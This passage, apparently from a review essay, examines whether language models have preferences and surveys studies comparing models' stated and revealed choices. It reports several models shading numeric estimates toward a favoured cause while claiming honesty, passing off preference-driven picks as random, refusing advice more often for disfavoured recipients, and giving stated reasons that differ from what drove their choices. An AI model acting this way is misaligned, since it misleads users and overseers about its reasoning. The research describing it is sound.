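The disagreement over whether "preference" refers to choices or to something behind them makes little practical difference for a chooser with an ordering. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that when choices satisfy all the standard consistency conditions, exactly one ordering fits them. Anyone who knows the choice function can therefore work out the ordering. The disagreement makes a large difference once choices cycle or shift with the menu.

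### Revealed preference as a summary of choices

On the revealed account, saying that someone prefers x to y means only that they choose x when both are available, or would if they had the chance. Samuelson steered economists towards this view in 1938, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in a 2008 defence of what they called mindless economics. Dietrich and List find three claims in it: only people's choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory; two theories that predict the same choices have the same content; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

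Economists who hold this view need not deny that people have minds. Beck (2024) rejects the view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, but grants that an economist who holds it can tell a waiter she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind, even though she uses the word differently in her work.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the best recent case for the revealed account. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty as well as by calculation, and psychologists have no agreed theory of how people choose. The same formal models fit the choices of rats and pigeons. If a preference is a summary of choices, one theory covers all these choosers, whatever mental processes produce their choices.

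Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, adds an argument based on what she drinks at breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. No strict ranking of "coffee" and "tea" fits both choices. To make them consistent, an observer has to describe the options in far more detail, including the meeting, the time available, how much tea is left and whether she wants to impress a tea drinker. But she explains her choices with simple attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee, and there is little reason to think she forms an attitude to each long description before she drinks. Thoma concludes that preferences over such descriptions are best read as summaries of choice, from which an observer can infer the simpler attitudes.

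Her case is at least as strong for language models, whose psychology researchers disagree about even more. The revealed account lets an evaluator apply the same tests to a chat model, a classifier and a person without deciding whether all three have desires.

Critics object that a summary of choices cannot explain them. If preferring falafel just means choosing it, then "she chose falafel because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection assumes the wrong view of explanation, and that showing how a choice fits a wider pattern can also explain it. In a 1949 passage that Thoma quotes, the economist Ian Little made a similar point by comparing preferences to a map of England, which helps people make sense of the terrain even though surveyors draw it only from that terrain.

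On the revealed account, a model whose choices fit no ordering has no preference ordering, hidden or otherwise, but its choice function can still support conclusions. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) describes a traveller who first rules out every hotel that costs more than another and has fewer stars, then picks her favourite from the rest. If adding an option makes such a chooser abandon her earlier pick without taking the new option, she never takes the earlier pick from any menu that contains the new one. When automatic rejection was added to the menu, GPT-4o-mini stopped choosing the phone screen but did not choose rejection. If it chooses as the traveller does, it will never pick a phone screen when automatic rejection is available, and a single counterexample would refute the theory.

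Rubinstein and Salant, though, think economists also need mental preferences, meaning attitudes that may differ from what choices suggest. In one of their examples, someone receives two candidates' files in a pile and takes candidate A's. An observer infers a preference for A, but the chooser never read the files and always takes the top one. Many language models similarly tend to pick the first option on a list. A defender of the revealed account can handle this case by recording the order of the files as well as the choice, as Rubinstein and Salant themselves recommend. If the files are shuffled and the choice is repeated a few times, the record will show a preference for whichever file is on top.

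Their other example is harder to answer. It is a person whose choices fit an ordering perfectly but who, because of some fault in how they decide, always takes whatever will make them least happy. Observing more of their choices would not expose the fault. This should worry anyone who wants to infer from a model's choices what would be good for it, though it need not matter to an evaluator who wants to predict what the model will do.

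### Stated preference as the model's own account

People have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as whether it is summer or winter, or what they would do as emperor of Rome. Rubinstein and Salant also describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both players like it best when they both pick a, second best when they both pick b, and least when they differ. A player's choices can show that she wants to match the other player, but not that she would rather they both picked a, because she controls only her own move. She could, however, state that preference. A language model is in the same position when asked whether it would rather people used it for medical research or for advertising, since nobody offers it that choice.

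What an agent says can also help distinguish between explanations that fit its choices equally well. Dietrich and List discuss a version of Sen's cake example in which a guest always takes the second-largest apple. She may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on an unusual taste for apples in particular surroundings. All three explanations fit her choices, but they predict different truthful answers if someone asked her, and different behavior in other situations.

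Dietrich and List see no reason to exclude her answer. Choices can be evidence for a preference without being the preference, just as pots are evidence for archaeologists' theories about how people lived. Other kinds of evidence can also be relevant.

Training shapes both what a model says about itself and what it chooses, so the influence of training alone is no reason to trust the choices more. The difficulty with self-reports is that a developer can train them separately. Suppose a developer rewards a model for replying that it has no preferences whenever a user asks. The model may go on picking the same tasks as before, in which case its denial results from the reward and gives the evaluator no information about how it chooses tasks.

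A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Every option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one. The models chose an option and named the attribute that had mattered most. From earlier choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the attribute that was decisive according to the weights only 61% of the time.

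That score is modest, since by a rough calculation a model that chose at random among the attributes on which its chosen option was better would match about half the time. But the models rarely gave an irrelevant reason in this test. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named packaging as decisive in at most 0.3% of answers.

On the stated account, a model whose choices cycle can still have a preference ordering, because it can disown some of those choices. An evaluator could show a model that it picked joke A over B, B over C and C over A, and ask it to rank them by how funny it really finds them. If it ranks them A, B, C, then that ranking is its preference on this account, and its choice of C over A was a lapse. If a model's choice shifts between menus, the evaluator should ask whether it stands by both choices. Sen's guest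 would stand by both and could explain why.

This only works if the model's answer is more than a reaction to being challenged. A model that tends to give way when users question it would retract a sensible choice as readily as a careless one. The statements may also form a cycle if the evaluator collects them one pair at a time. And an agent that ranks the jokes A, B, C when asked, but keeps paying to swap them in a circle, will still lose its money, so its choices matter more than its ranking for that risk.

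### Dispositional preference as a pattern of tendencies

Salt is soluble even in a dry jar. To call it soluble is to say what it would do in water, and people knew this about salt long before chemists could explain it. The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks preferences are like this. In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), he writes the general form of a disposition as

C [+ causal basis] → B,

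where C is a set of circumstances, B is the behaviour they trigger and the brackets hold whatever mechanism connects them. In the case of a preference, the circumstances include the chooser's beliefs.

One preference can have several mechanisms. Guala's example is Tony, who once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The first time someone offers it to him again, he feels sick and refuses. The second time, he feels nothing, but remembers the illness and decides against it. By the third time, he refuses out of habit. In all three cases, he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza. Guala adds that committees and crabs also have preferences, and that the mechanism need not be psychological. He therefore rejects both the view that preferences are behaviour and the view that they are always states of mind.

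The two accounts can sound alike because many defenders of the revealed account include what someone would choose as well as what they did choose. Beck shows the difference with a variation on Thoma's breakfast, in which an observer sees her only on days without a meeting. A ranking with coffee above tea summarises every observed choice perfectly, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because the same mechanism would make her drink tea before a meeting. Similarly, an evaluator who has tested a model only on pairs can summarise its choices from those pairs perfectly and still be wrong about its dispositions, which extend to menus of three.

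Many philosophers understand desire as a disposition to act. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper applies this definition to language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored records of goals, plans and observations. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's written backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then worked the answers into its plans. On Stalnaker's definition, it wanted to hold the party.

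Interpretationism, a related view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, supports the same conclusion for a different reason. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an observer can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. Unless the observer attributes the goal of a party to the agent, there is little to connect its many conversations.

On one version of the dispositional account, the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something also involves a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. If AI systems cannot feel anything, this theory implies that they want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still be acting on a desire. *AI Revealed Preferences* defines a preference as a disposition to choose, which requires no position on whether models are conscious.

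### How much inconsistency a preference can survive

Guala accepts intransitive preferences as preferences. One of his examples is a buyer who compares cars by counting the attributes on which each is better:

| Comparison | Better on two attributes | Better on one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X (comfort, speed) | Y (price) |
| Y or Z | Y (comfort, price) | Z (speed) |
| Z or X | Z (speed, price) | X (comfort) |

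Suppose a buyer picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A hiring committee can produce the same cycle if its three members rank three candidates differently and it settles each pair by majority vote. The buyer may stop cycling if someone helps her weigh all the attributes together. That help would do nothing for the committee, which needs a different voting rule because each member already has a clear ranking.

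A cycle in a language model's choices could have either cause. If the model counts attributes as the buyer does, a prompt that makes it weigh them might remove the cycle. If it mixes several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues suspect, the same prompt might sharpen each ordering and leave the cycle in place. The model's pairwise choices would look much the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to know what it is disposed to do under new prompts has to investigate the mechanism.

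For Guala, behaviour reveals a preference only if it changes systematically when costs and benefits change. Hermit crabs given electric shocks were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, which is evidence that they prefer good shells. A drug habit that no rise in price could change would fall outside the theory of choice.

*AI Revealed Preferences* describes a comparable test on language models. Each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 temperatures or 10, with lengths rising to 80 or 160. Among tasks that needed equally long answers, the models usually chose the shorter version more often if the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This pattern is evidence of a disposition even if no ordering fits all of a model's choices. By contrast, a model that answers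 "A" whatever the letter stands for has a disposition to say "A" but no preference among the options, because changing the options doesn't change its answer.

Interpretationists have reason to be stricter than Guala, because they hold that a chooser has preferences only if its behaviour can be understood as rational. They can attribute preferences to Sen's guest, whose manners explain her choices. But if a model cycles among three jokes for no reason anyone can find, they might conclude that it has no preference among them.

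A model could also be a borderline case, neither clearly having a preference nor clearly lacking one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a similar view of belief, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report. He thinks a being with only some of the dispositions typical of a belief is a borderline case of a believer. Freedman and Toni draw on his work when they describe their models as having "superficial beliefs", because the models' choices are predictable but match their reasons poorly. Similarly, if a model usually picks debugging over data entry, but says it enjoys both equally and switches when a third task appears, there may be no sharp answer to whether it prefers debugging.

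None of these philosophers gives a number for how much inconsistency is too much, and a single number for a whole model would be misleading. A model might choose honesty over a sale in every wording, position and menu an evaluator tries, yet choose joke A over B, B over C, and C over A. It has a firm preference for honesty, at least over sales, and perhaps none among the jokes. The tolerable rate of exceptions also depends on the stakes. A model that picks one joke over another 19 times in 20 prefers that joke for most purposes, but a developer could not rely on a model that deceives a customer one time in 20.

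### The belief problem

Guala describes two diners who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believes. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi this way would make bad predictions about what she will eat next.

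Daniel Hausman, who has pressed this objection since 2000, takes a preference to be a judgement in the chooser's mind that one option is better than another, once everything relevant has been considered. Dietrich and List reach a similar position by analogy with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, although nobody can see one directly. The best theories of choice require beliefs and preferences, so by the same standard these are real too. But the analogy supports only what a successful theory requires, so if no ordering fits a model's choices, it gives no reason to think that the model has one.

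Different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same choice. Suppose people take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain, multiplied by how much they mind getting wet, exceeds the nuisance of carrying it, which is set at 1. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 50% and minds getting wet at 4 will take the umbrella, since 0.5 × 4 = 2. So will someone who puts the chance at 20% and minds getting wet at 10. If either of them starts leaving the umbrella at home, they may think rain is less likely than before or mind getting wet less.

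A shift between menus raises the same doubt. If GPT-4o-mini took automatic rejection as a sign that the employer was strict, its belief about the task changed, but its view of phone screens may not have.

A behaviourist can reply that further choices separate a person's beliefs from their desires. Someone might be offered a choice between £1 if it rains and £1 if a card drawn from a full pack is a heart. If they choose the bet on rain, they think rain is more than 25% likely, however much they mind getting wet. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a rich enough set of preferences between bets determines both a chooser's probabilities and their utilities. But his theorem applies only to choosers who satisfy his axioms, which include transitivity, so the method fails for a model whose choices cycle.

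The evaluator could ask the model what it believes instead. Guala points out that this gives up the original aim, which was to do without psychological concepts. Asking also may not work well. When Yamin and colleagues put a model's own estimate of a patient's risk into the prompt, the model acted as if its costs had changed. The probability a model reports in one prompt may therefore not be the one it acts on in another.

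Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that beliefs matter but argues that they matter only for describing the options. On this view, which she calls a limited mentalism, preference is still only a pattern of choices, but between options as the chooser sees them. Beck sets out her two conditions on how an option is described. The description must agree with what the chooser believes about the option, as long as those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature of the situation that would change the choice if the chooser believed it was present rather than absent. Sam is therefore described as choosing what she took to be avocado cream, and Thoma as choosing tea on the morning of a meeting.

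Beck replies that the second condition still relies on preference, though it doesn't use the word. The description should include the meeting but not the colour of the kettle, and the natural explanation is that Thoma cares about staying calm but not about the kettle. Whoever decides which features to include is therefore using information about what motivates her.

This objection seems weaker for language models than for people, because an evaluator can add a feature to a prompt, remove it and see whether the choice changes, without a theory of why. The second condition is a bigger problem for testing consistency. Taken literally, it requires the description of a phone screen to include whether automatic rejection is available, because automatic rejection changed GPT-4o-mini's choice. The violation of alpha then disappears, as it does whenever descriptions include the whole menu. Broome's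 rule would keep the violation, but applying it requires the kind of judgement about good reasons that the revealed account was meant to avoid.

### Whose preference it is

Many preference studies assign the model a role, such as a professional comedian, a tenant or a shopper spending their own money. Its choices might then show what the model prefers or only what it predicts such a person would prefer.

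On the revealed account, a role assigned to the model is one of the circumstances in which it chooses. The evaluator can record one choice function for the model as a comedian and another for the model with no role, and on this account there is no further fact about which is truly the model's. The evaluator should still keep the records separate, because if the model always picks joke A over joke B as a comedian and B over A as a kindergarten teacher, the combined record will look inconsistent even though each character has a clear ranking.

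Role-play is a more serious problem for the stated account. A model playing a miser should say that it values money above everything. The statement is true of the miser, but it shows only that the model can play one. Removing the role may not solve the problem, because a chat model with no special instructions still speaks as the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. When it says "I prefer", the word "I" may refer to that assistant rather than to the underlying model, which can speak as many other characters.

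The dispositional account can distinguish a language model's desires from those of an agent built on it. The agents in Smallville all ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but each had its own backstory and memories. Only the agent whose backstory included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party set out to plan one. If the desire had belonged to the language model, every agent would have had it, so it belonged to that agent, meaning the model together with its stored records. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute beliefs and desires to agents of this kind, and note that a language model by itself cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans.

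The assistant character's preferences are harder to separate from the model's own in an ordinary chatbot, because no file lists the assistant's goals. An evaluator can still give the model other roles and see which tendencies remain. A tendency that disappears when the model plays a miser belongs to the assistant character. One that persists through many roles, including some that call for the opposite behaviour, is a better candidate for a preference of the model itself.

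*AI Revealed Preferences* found that nearly all the models it tested favoured questions whose answers resembled what models write when they are free to write anything, which it calls a preference for leisure. The paper leaves open where this preference comes from. The assistant character might be the source, since developers train their assistants in broadly similar ways, but the paper argues that such questions have little to do with what training rewards. Repeating the experiment with the models in other roles would help settle this.

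Who holds a language model's preferences matters to anyone who thinks that preferences give a system a claim to good treatment. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites several philosophers on this possibility, including Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. If the preferences belong to a character, one model could host thousands of characters with conflicting preferences, and satisfying those of the assistant character would do nothing for the rest.

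A safety evaluator can choose what to measure based on how people will use the model. A company that runs a customer-service agent under one fixed set of instructions needs to know what that character will do, regardless of what underlies it. A developer that lets the public write the instructions has to test many characters, because a preference for honesty held only by the assistant character gives no protection once a user asks for a different character.

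## Whether different measurements of preference agree

An evaluator could ignore the dispute over what a preference is if a model's statements, choices and later conduct all gave the same ranking. When they differ, the evaluator has to decide which to believe. Researchers have compared these measurements in many ways and found that, in general, the more similar two methods are, the better their results agree.

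Several of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank n options by each measurement, and let d be the gap between an option's two positions. Then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For unrelated rankings of n options, it averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is about 0.26 for 16 options, so a correlation of 0.2 would be no sign of agreement.

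### Asking the same thing twice

The easiest test is to repeat a measurement. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* fitted scores to a model's choices between tasks, then reran the procedure three times with different random seeds. The new scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. The procedure is repeatable, but rerunning it would not reveal a bias in the questions, because the bias would affect every run.

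Changing the question format is a harder test. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, 2,556 pairs in all. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients in a single reply. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. When told to rank the recipients alphabetically, the models did so almost perfectly, and the alphabetical rankings were unrelated to their preferences, so the preference rankings were not just a default order for listing names.

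However, both formats required a ranking. GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as an answer, so agreement between two formats without a neutral option is weak evidence that a format with one would give the same result.

### Principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* compares the principles a model endorses with its choices in concrete scenarios. It has 23 general questions, each with several scenarios. It words each general question in ten ways, and the share of answers that favour a principle is the model's stated preference. The share of scenario choices that follow the same principle is its revealed preference. The deviation is the absolute difference between the two shares. For example, a model that endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings and follows it in five of ten scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. These were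 the average deviations for two models:

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Risk | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reciprocity | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Some deviation would appear by chance even without a real gap. If a model picked each principle half the time in both settings, and each share came from ten answers, the average deviation would be about 0.18. Most of the figures in the table are well above that. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a deviation of 1, which means it always endorsed one principle and always chose by the other.

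A larger problem is that the general question and the scenario often test different things. One general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter, who is choosing between a good-looking woman and a better-paid one. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still, as Peter, choose the better-paid woman. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the scenarios involves sacrificing two, so a model could accept the first and refuse the second without contradicting itself.

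A third general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes when describing jobs. In the matching scenario, the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to this prompt and to the one about Peter, and her objections seem right. The deviations show that context changes these models' answers a great deal, but only some of them are real conflicts between what a model says and what it chooses. In the others, the scenario raises a different issue from the general question.

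### What happens when models may decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* compares two measurements of models' preferences among the same 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values. They ranked the values by how often each one won in the abstract questions, ranked them again by the actions the models chose, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

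The correlation between the models' preferences in the two settings depended on where they could give neutral answers. When the models had to choose in both settings, the correlation varied widely from model to model. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions only, it rose sharply. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2, which chance could produce, to about 0.7. When the models could give neutral answers in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

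Forced choice records weak opinions as preferences. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so allowing models to answer neutrally removed many of these weak comparisons. The remaining comparisons better predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas, which explains the rise. This held most strongly for capable models. Across the 16 models with a published capability score, the score correlated at 0.58 with the agreement between the two rankings when neutral answers were allowed, and at −0.2 when both settings used forced choice.

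The correlation fell because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, not because what they said conflicted with what they did. A model that stays neutral 98% of the time leaves only 60 dilemmas from which to rank 16 values, and a ranking based on so little data will agree with almost no other ranking. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in such cases.

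The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers it is allowed to give. Forcing a choice in the abstract questions exaggerates the gap. Whether it also distorts the results on the dilemmas depends on what the model will face in use. An agent that must either send an email or not send it cannot answer "depends", so a forced choice represents its situation fairly. But if an agent can stop and ask its user, it will often do so, and the neutral answer then represents the behavior the evaluator wants to predict.

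Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its system prompt before the dilemmas. If the gap arose because the details of a case distracted models from their stated values, this reminder should have closed it. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many others, including all the Claude models, became less consistent. The number of values may be part of the problem. An earlier study that they cite improved alignment by about 23% with three values but by only 4% with six.

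### Reported reasons and inferred ones

When the models Freedman and Toni tested chose between drugs, policies and software, the attribute they named as decisive often differed from the one inferred from their earlier choices. The inference multiplies each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute, and the attribute with the largest product counts as decisive. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If the chosen drug is one level more effective and two levels safer, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2, so safety counts as decisive.

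Many of the mismatches were close calls like this one. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions. The models named a different attribute 42% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11% of the time in the quarter with the largest. They report their main reason fairly well when one reason clearly dominates.

In 314 cases, the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one inferred from its earlier choices. The researchers tested which account to trust by deleting one of the two attributes from the descriptions. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the model's decision 59% of the time, while deleting the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. Some decisions would have changed on a repeat anyway, but that applies equally to both figures, so the inferred attribute had more influence on the decision than the named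 one.

The study of medical decisions by Yamin and colleagues points the same way, since error weights inferred from a model's diagnoses matched its decisions far better than the weights it reported. The models usually exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. But the inferred weights failed to predict how much the models' decisions would improve when Yamin and colleagues gave them the true probability of illness. The predicted improvements had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual ones, so larger predicted improvements tended to accompany smaller actual ones. Giving the models this probability had changed how they weighed errors, as giving them their own estimates had.

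### Choices followed by work

In all of these experiments the model only said what it would do, so *AI Revealed Preferences* made its models begin the tasks they picked. The tasks included answering questions from Quora and doing professional work. Economists use the same design with people, who have a reason to choose honestly if they will receive what they choose.

The objection to hypothetical choices is reasonable, but the paper does not show that real consequences change a model's answers, because it does not also have the same models choose between the same tasks hypothetically. It is also unclear whether a model loses anything by doing a task, as a person would lose an afternoon.

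The experiment does show how consistent the choices are. In 900 pairs of questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's score on an index of capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate. Bias towards options in one position explains part of this. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models, favoured whichever professional task came first by odds of 257 to 1, and a model with that much bias will produce cycles whatever its preferences between the tasks. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation was −0.43, which could be due to chance. For professional tasks, leaving out the seven most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is no evidence of a trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* argues for the unfiltered figures, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent either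 way. That is true, but the improvement with capability may then mean only that more capable models take both options into account.

The models also had similar tastes. The paper compared each pair of models' rankings of ten kinds of question and nine sectors of the economy. The median correlation was 0.79 for kinds of question and 0.53 for sectors. Models generally liked explaining concepts and disliked making ethical judgements. They favoured technical and scientific work, and ranked real estate last. Agreement on individual items was lower, at 0.63 for questions and 0.46 for professional tasks. The shared tastes make it less likely that the rankings are accidents of one model's sampling, but a habit all the models share, such as favouring well-written prompts, would also produce this agreement.

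The models' choices also agreed with what they do when nobody gives them a task. The researchers asked each model to write 20 essays about anything it liked. Another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and common subjects included memory, attention and silence. The "leisure" questions that nearly all the models favoured came from these essays. The agreement may not extend beyond writing, because the models did different things when they had free time and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

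### Advice and refusals

A developer cares about preferences mainly because they might affect work that has nothing to do with choosing. A model might give slanted advice, for instance, or do a poor job for people it ranks low. After measuring preferences among the 72 recipients, Slama and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in separate conversations:

| Later behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
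|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | ρ = 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | ρ = 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise on less-preferred recipients | ρ = 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions for a recipient's benefit | positive in two models, slightly negative in one, none in two |
| Completing multi-step tasks for a recipient's benefit | no detectable effect |

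The correlations for advice are higher than the 0.91 to 0.92 between the two ways of measuring preferences. This suggests these models treat "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" as nearly the same question. The prompt told the model that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged it to give its own opinion. The result still matters to users, who may take such advice as impartial.

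Refusals are better evidence, since a model that refuses does not state a preference. Slama and colleagues repeated each request for advice until the model answered, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when they preferred the recipients less. Three of the models nearly always explained refusals involving highly preferred recipients by calling the choice a personal decision, but they gave that reason in only 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least preferred ones. A user who read only one refusal could not have seen these differences.

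Each prompt said that the user would donate prize money to a named recipient if the answers were correct. Two models answered more accurately for recipients they liked, but the effects were tiny. One of them answered 89.5% of the questions correctly for its favourite recipients and 88.9% for those it liked least. The researchers tested only ten recipients per model in the multi-step tasks, which included web research and computer security puzzles, so they could have missed an effect this small.

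### Whether preferred outcomes make models try harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They fitted rankings to seven models' choices among outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Language models judged the entries in pairs, comparing one written for an outcome the writer ranked high with one for an outcome it ranked low, without knowing which was which.

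The entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard produced an entry that won 76.8% of the time, and telling them they were "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced one that won 61.2% of the time.

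The finding is harder to interpret because the promised outcome can affect the quality of the work. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. But in three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones meant saving lives. A model may rank saving elephants above saving cockroaches and still write an equally good essay for a sponsor who would save cockroaches. Models may respond to whether an outcome is acceptable rather than to its exact place in their ranking. Training to avoid harm could produce this response even if the models had no preference among the acceptable outcomes.

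Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar response to good and bad outcomes in a task where the outcomes should not have affected the answer. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one case, where that side was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure in steps to 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest best guess.

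The bet shows that values affect behaviour, but the researchers inferred those values partly from the behaviour itself. In another experiment, they measured preferences separately by asking models how much they liked various leisure activities. In fresh conversations, they asked the models to pick one of two activities at random for a user who could not decide. GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, tended to pick the activity they had said they liked more, even when they had access to a clock that could have supplied a random number. Their stated preferences therefore predicted choices that they usually presented as random.

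These findings are compatible with the results on effort. A tie-break or a guess about giraffes has many acceptable answers, so a slight preference can decide the answer without making it visibly worse. Writing a worse essay means failing at the task, which training strongly discourages. But preferences may sometimes affect effort too. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

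### From simple choices to games

Choices made in one setting may still predict choices in another if the settings are alike. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models 15 sets of simple choices, most of them standard tests from behavioural economics, such as dividing money with another person or paying to reduce pollution. The models then played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. In each game, the model had to balance its own earnings against the partner's earnings and the environment.

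The researchers described every outcome by the player's money X, the partner's money Y and the effect on the environment E, and gave it the value

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

divided by a constant. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. Suppose that a player cares only about money, and that each token it contributes costs it 0.5 on balance and gives its partner 0.8. It should contribute if 0.8a is greater than 0.5(1 − a), which happens when a is above about 0.38.

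A player who contributes little may be selfish or short-sighted. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated several decision habits along with the weights, such as how heavily the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead and how often it repeats its last move. Preferences estimated from the simple choices did not consistently predict play in the games, but models of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict play in the other two.

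This favours measuring preferences in a setting that resembles the one of interest. It does not show that the simple tests measured the wrong values, because how far ahead a model plans and whether it repeats itself also affect play, whatever its values, and a single choice about dividing money cannot show either habit. The experiment also assigned the models 24 profiles, such as caring only about the environment. The weights inferred from play broadly followed these profiles, though how closely varied with the model and the game.

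### Which measure predicts which behaviour

A model's stated preferences predict its advice and supposedly random picks well, and they are easy to collect. For familiar decisions, such as diagnoses or choices between drugs, its past choices are a better guide than the priorities it states, but they become unreliable when the situation changes, even if the only change is an extra number in the prompt. Neither stated preferences nor past choices have so far predicted much about the quality of a model's work, and an instruction to try hard affects quality more than any of the model's known preferences.

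None of these experiments tested whether preferences lead a model to pursue hidden aims. Slama and colleagues used simple tasks, kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and did not look for strategic concealment. A model that showed no favouritism in their tests could still behave differently if it had more time to plan and more to gain.

Measurements of preference disagree, so an evaluator's findings can depend on which concept of preference they use. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes rankings in which models value people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. An evaluator who counts choices between such outcomes as preferences would report a serious bias, while one who requires a preference to also shape the model's work would find little evidence of bias, since these rankings did not affect the quality of its writing.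 Even the second finding would not reassure a hospital that wanted help deciding which patients to treat first. That decision is much closer to the choices that revealed the bias than to writing an essay, so the hospital would need to test the model on decisions about patients.

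## What an evaluation can report when no ordering fits

An evaluator may test a model on the right kind of decision and still find that no ordering fits the model's choices. The evaluator must then report something other than a ranking. An invented example with three options is small enough to work through completely.

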